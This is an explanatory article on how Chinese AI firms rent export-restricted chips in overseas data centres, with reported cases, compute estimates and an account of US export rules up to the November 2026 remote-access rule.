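# Renting overseas cloud compute as a substitute for importing restricted AI chips

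## Renting AI computing power and why barred firms do it

Companies that need large amounts of computing power for artificial intelligence can buy chips or rent time on chips that someone else owns. United States export controls limit who may buy the most capable chips, but until late 2026 it was unclear how far they also limited who could rent them. Chinese companies that could not freely buy these chips have rented them in data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. This is usually called remote access. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips or any accompanying software or technology.

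A drawback of renting for the customer is that the provider keeps the chips. The provider may be able to see what the customer runs, has reasons to find out who the customer is, and can end the service. This is the basis for the argument that rented computing power is unsuitable for a covert frontier program, which trains models at or near the most capable level of the day while hiding the work from authorities that forbid, limit or inspect it. How well the argument holds depends a good deal on the kind of rental, which can range from a fraction of one chip for an hour to an entire building for years.

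### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying numbers and adding up the results, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which chip companies first made for drawing images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as now the state of the art for supercomputing and AI. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, is typical of the chips at issue. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts.

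One accelerator is far too small to train a large model. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold in memory, and training needs several times that much memory for intermediate values. Developers therefore use a cluster of many servers, commonly with eight accelerators each, on a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same model. The chips inside an H100 server exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, according to Nvidia, and a separate high-speed network connects the servers.

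During training, each accelerator runs a small batch of data through the model and calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the error. The accelerators then pool their results, update the parameters and start on the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times. Because they pool results on every pass, the accelerators have to be close together, but the people directing them can be far away.

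The developer and the cluster exchange comparatively little data. The developer sends the training data and gets back the finished model's parameters, called weights. A training text of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at roughly four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in a little over 13 hours. The same line can return the 140 gigabytes of weights in about two minutes. Commands and progress logs add almost nothing, so a team can direct a cluster on another continent much as it would direct one across town. Distance matters somewhat more for inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests, because each user waits on the connection, though for text the extra delay is a fraction of a second.

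### Measuring computing power: TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because industry data sheets customarily count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result is used.

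Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. The regulation counts only dense calculation, which halves the figure to about 989 trillion. *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a page from Spheron, a company that rents out such chips, lists both numbers. The data-sheet figure already includes the rule's factor of 2, so the result is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The result is the same at 8 bits, where the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. At 64 bits the chip does 67 trillion operations a second, which gives 67 × 64, or 4,288, but the rule uses the highest value.

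According to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it, an exporter calculates the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one. A server of eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656, and a cluster of 128 such servers, or 1,024 H100s, has about 16.2 million. Newer hardware can reach the same total with far fewer chips. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) put the TPP of Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 and its B300 at about 54,000, so a rack of 72 B200s has an aggregate TPP of nearly 2.6 million.

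BIS's strictest category of controlled chips covers those with a TPP of at least 4,800, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold and nearly ten times the lower one. The think tank IFP's figure of "almost 10x" fits only the lower threshold.

TPP measures arithmetic performance but not memory. Nvidia's H200, from 2024, has the same processor as the H100 and therefore the same TPP, but IFP points out that its larger and faster memory makes it better at inference. So two clusters with the same total TPP can differ quite a lot in what they are good for.

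### Forms of rental

The smallest rental is the hourly cloud instance. The customer opens an account, starts a virtual machine with one or more accelerators attached, and pays by the hour until it is switched off. An instance can also use only part of a chip, since Nvidia lets operators divide an H100 into as many as seven parts. On 17 November 2026, Spheron listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour, or $2.20 for "spot" capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can usually take it back at short notice. Prices for the same chip vary by provider, and in April 2026 CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) listed a range from $1.65 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.88 at Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

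Hourly instances are fine for experiments, but a training run needs many accelerators running together on one fast network for weeks, so customers reserve a cluster. The provider is the company that rents out the computing power, whether or not it owns the building or the chips. It sets aside a fixed number of servers, and the customer commits to paying for them for a set term, whether or not it uses them. At Spheron's hourly list price, 1,024 H100s would cost about $1.95 million for thirty days. Customers who commit for a year or more generally negotiate a lower rate.

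With bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole servers and controls the software on them, from the operating system up. The provider still runs the building, the power and the outside network connection. On an ordinary cloud instance, the provider also runs a layer of software underneath the customer's, which divides the server among tenants and keeps them apart. Large training customers often prefer bare metal because they can tune the system to their own code and lose no performance to the provider's layer. Many reserved clusters are bare metal.

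In the largest rentals, one tenant takes a whole site. The tenant signs a contract for several years, often before the chips have arrived or the building is finished, and the provider then buys hardware to suit that tenant. In practice, this is close to ownership, because the tenant has a large say in which chips are installed and uses all of them. The provider keeps legal title to the chips and controls access to the building, and it may have no other large customer.

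Lawyers tend to classify all these arrangements as infrastructure as a service. Paying for answers from a model that another company has trained and operates is different, because the customer doesn't decide what the chips compute.

### The parties in the chain

A rental contract may have only two parties, but several other companies are usually involved in supplying the computing power. A chip maker such as Nvidia or AMD designs the accelerator and sells it, largely to server vendors, which build it into servers. A site owner provides the building, with its power and cooling, and may lease out halls. A cloud operator installs servers in those halls, keeps them running and rents out their computing power. Resellers buy capacity from operators and sell it under their own names. The tenant is the customer that runs its work on the chips.

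Amazon fills most of these roles itself. In other deals each role belongs to a separate company, sometimes in a separate country, so no single company knows the whole arrangement. The server vendor knows which operator bought the machines but may never hear of the tenant. The site owner can see how much electricity is used but not whose work is using it. The operator may know only the reseller that pays the bill. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the American rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by covering access through an intermediary. The rule can also place duties on the owner of a data center as well as on its operator.

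### Export controls and the chip that does not move

Officials designed export controls for goods that move. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a license to ship a listed item out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country to a new user or use. The regulations also cover certain items made abroad with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100. Since October 2022, BIS has used these powers to restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for developing and deploying frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.

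Whether a sale needs a license depends mainly on where the chip is going and where the recipient or its parent company is based. The most important of BIS's country groups is Country Group D:5, which lists the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which for this purpose includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately. Under the 2023 rule, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced accelerators to any of these places with a presumption of denial. Under the same rule, a company operating elsewhere counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

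Suppose three companies each wanted to import a server with eight H100s in 2024. A company in Shanghai would have needed a license because of its location, and almost certainly would not have got one. Its subsidiary in Singapore would have needed one because of its parent. A Malaysian-owned cloud operator in Malaysia could have imported the server without a license. The Shanghai company could then have rented the server and logged in from its own offices.

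Only data crossed a border at that last step. BIS had advised, in guidance on cloud computing that WilmerHale quotes, that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." On that reading, the controls restricted who could hold the chip, but not who could use it. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered some rentals of this kind, but lawyers dispute this.

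Companies that failed the headquarters test had less convenient alternatives to renting. A legal analysis in the National Law Review lists two: getting chips diverted through a third country, which was illegal, or designing their own and paying a foundry outside China to make them. Renting abroad gave companies the use of Nvidia's chips without importing or designing anything, and it appeared to be legal.

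The ban on buying has also loosened a little. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is below that threshold, as is AMD's MI325X, narrowly, at 20,919. The B200 and B300 are well above it, and a restricted company that wanted those chips still had much more to gain from renting than from applying for a license.

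As controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked in trade figures among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies. The National Law Review's lawyers attribute this to data centers built to sell computing power into China, though they think some of the chips probably went on to China too.

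## How Chinese firms have rented restricted chips abroad, 2022 to 2026

Public knowledge of these rentals comes mostly from the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and the technology news site The Information. Their reporters relied largely on anonymous sources with knowledge of the deals. Company announcements and official documents confirm parts of some cases, and executives have occasionally spoken openly. Providers seldom name their Chinese customers, so the chips and the data center are often better documented than the customer.

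### Google, Microsoft and Oracle

Data centers in Southeast Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since the first American controls in October 2022, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Business Standard summarized. Juro Osawa and Aaron Holmes of The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. They also reported that Chinese customers could turn to many smaller providers, some American but more of them European or Asian.

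That report was about what the companies offered, and it is much harder to find out how much Chinese firms rented. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to add up all of China's computing power for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. He thinks Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States too, though he concedes that there is much less information about those rentals. He thinks most prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

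Zakaria treated a cluster involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as the biggest unknown in his count of rented chips. The cluster is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from November 2026, adds an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. Oracle had also reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company, for five years. It cancelled that lease in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern, shortly before BIS issued its rule on remote access.

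### Hard drives to Malaysia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, according to Asia Times. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips. The engineers planned to take the finished models back to China.

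Other outlets' accounts of the Journal's story name neither the company nor the data center, so this case rests almost entirely on the Journal's reporting. An AFP report published by Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), quotes Malaysia's trade ministry as saying it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips are not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers there may make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls is illegal. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said Beijing requires Chinese firms to obey local law, and objected to any pressure on other countries to limit their cooperation with China. Neither government disputed that the rental had happened.

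### INF Tech in Indonesia

In its next investigation, in November 2025, the Journal traced a batch of Blackwell chips through the chain of companies that usually stands between Nvidia and a tenant. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200 and includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in all, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat rented them to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports, citing the Journal, that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder runs the AI institute, joined the negotiations, though INF Tech alone signed the contract.

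Racks of Nvidia Blackwell chips were in place in Jakarta by October 2025 for training INF Tech's finance and scientific research models, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips "made their way to China"*. That headline is wrong, since the chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely.

INF Tech told the Journal that it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said every foreign customer goes through the same checks, "whether it is a U.S. company or a China company." Nvidia said it had vetted its partners. Neither INF Tech nor Indosat denied the deal in the replies that Tom's Hardware printed, so the parties and location are close to admitted. The price and the account of the negotiations still depend on the Journal's sources.

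INF Tech's cluster was small by modern standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 5,800 H100s. Tan judges this enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust a finished model with further training), but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's largest technology companies were training their main models in Southeast Asia. Alibaba had trained Qwen and ByteDance had trained Doubao at least partly on Nvidia chips in data centers there, which they leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia. Operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had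 designed to comply with the controls. In May 2025, the administration withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted such leases.

Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reports that the companies trained their models abroad, brought the weights back to China, and increasingly ran the finished models on Chinese chips such as Huawei's. Chinese rules keep private data in the country, so the companies could train general models overseas but had to do any further training on Chinese users' data at home.

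Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times, "you can't import chips, but you can export your data to train your model." He was talking about renting chips abroad in general and named no customer. GDS still owns a quarter of DayOne, formerly its international arm, which runs data centers in Johor, Batam and Bangkok.

The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* describes an August 2026 Bloomberg report, based on documents Bloomberg had reviewed, that Alibaba accessed Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation. The contract ran through a Singaporean shell company under a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned. Zakaria cites a Wall Street Journal report on ByteDance's work with Nvidia through a provider called Aolani Cloud.

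The two companies also applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026, which ChinaTalk summarizes. BIS returned every application without action. The companies would have owned these chips rather than rented them, but the applications are official evidence of how much computing power they wanted outside China.

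### Tencent's Japanese provider

In December 2025 the Financial Times identified Tencent as the main customer of Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into AI data centers. According to the newspaper, as quoted in Zuhair's *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips*, the contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered access to a large part of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips.

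The Russian trade site ServerNews breaks down the total of 15,000 chips in *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200s for a site near Osaka, and the equipment reached Japan in August. A second contract, worth $800 million, was for a site in Sydney. In December Datasection said the first 10,000 B300s for that site would cost $521 million. Tan describes all 15,000 chips as B200s, but the two purchases were for 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s.

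Datasection has confirmed that it has a "large customer" but has not named it. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that the customer was Tencent and that a Tokyo company called NowNaw acted as an intermediary. The details of the money, sites and hardware come largely from Datasection's own dealings. Datasection maintains that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia both approved its use of the chips, and all the parties said they were obeying the law.

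If the reports are right, Tencent had far more computing power than INF Tech. Its 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 47,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's ratio for the B200 and comparing the B300 with the H100 by TPP. Tencent also had most of the Osaka site to itself, so the arrangement was closer to leasing a building than to renting chips by the hour.

### Talks over Nvidia's Rubin chips

Nvidia presented Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Chinese AI companies were already negotiating for Rubin systems in data centers outside China, particularly in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The report does not establish that any of them signed a deal.

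Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists reasons why renting might still leave Chinese developers behind. A tenant may have to share capacity, wait for the operator's schedule and accept limits on customizing the system. Insiders told the Journal that renting Blackwells had been costly and awkward. Most of these drawbacks come from sharing a cluster and matter less to a customer that rents a whole site, as Tencent reportedly did in Osaka. Money may constrain Chinese firms more. UBS put the combined capital spending of China's largest cloud companies at about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American counterparts spent.

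### The compute behind Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. It drew more official attention than any earlier case, partly because of where Moonshot apparently got the chips to train it.

The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips that included Blackwells. No single supplier could provide enough, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot's engineers also tuned the network between separate data centers so the chips could work together. This is a partial exception to the rule that a training cluster must be in one place. The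 need to combine suppliers also suggests that large, uniform blocks of rented Blackwells were scarce.

About a week before that report, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot on X of obtaining servers with GB300 systems, which are built around the B300, and of using other GB300 systems in Thailand. Acquiring such servers for use in China would have broken the export controls, but using them remotely in Thailand was generally legal as the rules were then enforced. Asianet Newsable described the two together as a breach of US restrictions. The post, as reported, included no evidence, and Bloomberg found that Kratsios had not coordinated it with the Commerce Department. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

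In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. According to ChinaTalk, his analysis found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from the four laboratories. Analyzing a model can suggest which type of chip was used, but not whether the chip was rented or smuggled. That distinction matters for DeepSeek, because the Financial Times had reported a year earlier that, unlike the other large developers, it trained inside China on chips it had stockpiled.

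The Information's sources and Kratsios both say Moonshot used Blackwells, and DePue's analysis is consistent with this. The accounts differ on where the chips were and who owned them. Two of them could be reconciled if the Chinese cloud providers ran capacity in Thailand, but the reports don't confirm this. The number of chips is also unclear.

Moonshot, which relied heavily on H20s to run K3, was soon short of chips and stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of the launch. CNBC later reported that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe. According to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, three of CNBC's four sources said that Moonshot wanted Blackwell systems, two said that it wanted them for inference, and one also knew of interest in training. Moonshot did not comment. It had no real option to buy chips instead,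 not even the H200. Washington had opened the H200 to case-by-case review in January, but Beijing was blocking H200 imports at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Moonshot signed a $150 million contract in Indonesia with a Southeast Asian provider for a cluster of B300s, which was expected to start operating in 2027 at the earliest. It agreed to pay about half the money in advance, compared with a more typical 15 percent. It dropped the deal after BIS issued its new rule. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) attributes this account to The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge.

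### Legality and openness

Until November 2026, lawyers and officials mostly treated these rentals as lawful. Export control lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that INF Tech's arrangement complied with US rules. In May 2026, Tan considered such rentals legal even in data centers inside the United States. He wrote that BIS could have attached conditions on remote access when it licensed chip exports, but had generally chosen not to. After Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries where Chinese firms used chips remotely. The Next Web noted that this was odd for an enforcement agency, since the activity was not illegal. BIS has since claimed that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, so "lawful as then enforced" is a safer description than "lawful".

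Tan calls the arrangements "not clandestine or illicit", and that is fair, though the companies did not advertise them. Alibaba contracted through a shell company and Tencent reportedly through an intermediary. DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer known only as a technology company with a leading short-form video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. But Datasection published the value of its contracts, Indosat's chief executive defended serving Chinese customers, and a GDS director explained the practice to a journalist. Such discretion protects a company from bad publicity and political pressure, but reporters still identified most of the customers, in some cases within weeks of the chips' arrival.

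These cases are only indirect evidence of whether a customer could hide a frontier program in rented data centers. No law clearly forbade the reported rentals, so the tenants presumably took less trouble over secrecy than a company facing prosecution would. The known cases are also the ones that leaked, so nobody can tell from them how many rentals went unnoticed.

### How much compute China rents

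Analysts measure the total in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory, so it undervalues chips such as the H20 that are better at inference than at training.

For ChinaTalk's April estimate, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range to see how the results varied. He used ranges for the sizes of the overseas clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use, with a narrow range where journalists had a count, as for INF Tech. He added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. He called this part of his work "the mother of all uncertainties."

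Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity set aside for American frontier laboratories left 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduced that to about 9 million. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound, provided the reports are accurate.

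The Institute for Progress counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud capacity together. Nikkei Asia, as relayed by Business Standard, reports the result as shares of China's total AI computing capacity. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, puts rented chips at 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These underlying figures work out to 22 and 32 percent, consistent with Nikkei's rounded shares.

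| Estimate | Made in | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | over a third |
| King | May 2026 | between 0.67 and 9 million | not given |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 1 million, rising to 2.8 million by end of 2027 | a quarter by end of 2026, a third by end of 2027 |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | a fifth overall, a third of what is usable for frontier training |

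Apart from King's upper limit, the estimates of current use are all near a million H100s. They differ more on how much computing power China has in total. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from over a third to a fifth between April and November because its new model put China's total much higher, not because Chinese firms rented less. If 1.2 million H100s is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, compared with IFP's estimate of 4.6 million. The rented share is higher for frontier training because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

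The agreement on a million is weaker evidence than it looks because King's lower limit and Zakaria's simulation both depend on press reports about the same few deals. A mistake about one of the large deals, such as the Johor cluster, would affect both. ChinaTalk's later data also indicate that April's median of just over a million was probably too high. According to Epoch AI's tracking, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Subtracting that from 1.2 million leaves at most half a million at the start of the year.

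Nick Corvino checked the national total in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs need. His estimate was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly Zakaria's total. But it assumes that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, and each percentage point of change in that assumption changes the estimate by about 186,000. The match also provides little information about rentals, since Corvino did not estimate them separately.

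Zakaria also doubted that Chinese firms could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the network delay between China and the data centers. This is probably wrong, since the delay matters little in training, and the reports on Qwen and Doubao describe Chinese firms training models on rented chips.

Three data centers in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

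The growth forecasts predate the November 2026 rule. IFP's figure of 2.8 million for the end of 2027 would mean rented capacity nearly triples in about a year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, had expected the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts of data center power. American data centers should have about 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

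## When renting counts as an export under United States law

Because rented chips stay where they are, companies and their lawyers long treated renting as outside United States export controls. The November 2026 rule still applies its license requirement to the hardware, but whether a company needs a license depends on who will use the computing power. A company now needs a license to ship advanced chips to a data center that rents enough of their computing power to restricted customers, meaning companies that are headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau or have an ultimate parent there. A data center outside the United States that already has the chips needs a license before it takes on such customers.

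### Computing capacity as a service

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written reply to a question about how the regulations apply, BIS advised that computing capacity is a service outside the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm. BIS took a similar approach to software. It saw no export when a company ran a program on a server in the United States and let people abroad use it over a network, as long as the users could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

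Wiley concludes that until November 2026 the controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a license. But shipping chips to an overseas data center is an export, so BIS could regulate rentals indirectly, based on what the shipment was for.

### Chips "for" restricted companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule in October 2023 with wording that could cover renting. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" that failed the headquarters test. That plainly covered a Chinese company buying through a foreign subsidiary, but "for" could also describe a company that only rents the chips and never receives them. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS did not expressly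 say in 2023 that the rule covered renters, and the rental business in Southeast Asia grew up on the narrower reading that it did not.

The Biden administration dealt with rentals more openly in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. It would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the country and the size of the order. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Under a separate exception for 18 destinations, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, some buyers would have had to certify that they would not pass chips on to anyone outside the group. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, this certification expressly covered renting out infrastructure. For shipments above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the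 exporter would have had to give BIS the certificate before shipping.

Exporters never had to comply with most of this. The first compliance date was 15 May 2025 and the last 15 January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the announcement followed protests from industry and from American allies and partners. BIS promised a replacement but did not issue one for eighteen months.

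The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful category of chips into its own worldwide license requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the older one still applied to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it did. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) is about a page long and does not mention rentals. It refers in one place to exports "to" restricted companies and in others to items "for" them, without explaining whether the two differ. BIS also told bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice." An operator with Chinese tenants could easily have taken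 this as permission to keep renting to them.

By August 2026 BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing remote access country by country, but BIS had not yet publicly called such rentals a violation.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, including access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that BIS had argued for the bill but that it had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

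### How the November 2026 rule came into force

BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026, filed it for public inspection the next day, and published it in the Federal Register on 19 November, when it took effect. Some press reports give other dates, and some confuse the effective date with a 90-day deadline that applies only to existing sites. The rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments and decides whether to revise it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027 because the sixtieth day after publication is a public holiday.

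The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule calls AI chips "SI semiconductors" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

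In the preamble to its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it wants to keep restricted companies from using American chips remotely to train advanced models. It says such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones. A Chinese company already needs a license to buy the chips for a building in Malaysia, and BIS sees no reason to let the company rent the same chips there without one.

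### The 12 million TPP threshold

The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires a license to send advanced accelerators, servers containing them, or related software and technology to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted customers. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case. An exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking, because BIS expects it to obtain evidence of the data center's customer checks.

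The usual license exceptions do not apply, and BIS will decide applications case by case. This policy is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling a B200 to China. Applicants can't infer much from it, though, because BIS returned without action Alibaba's and ByteDance's applications for H200s in Southeast Asia.

BIS did not convert the threshold into hardware, but the lawyers in the National Law Review did:

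| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2.59 million | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3.89 million | 4 |

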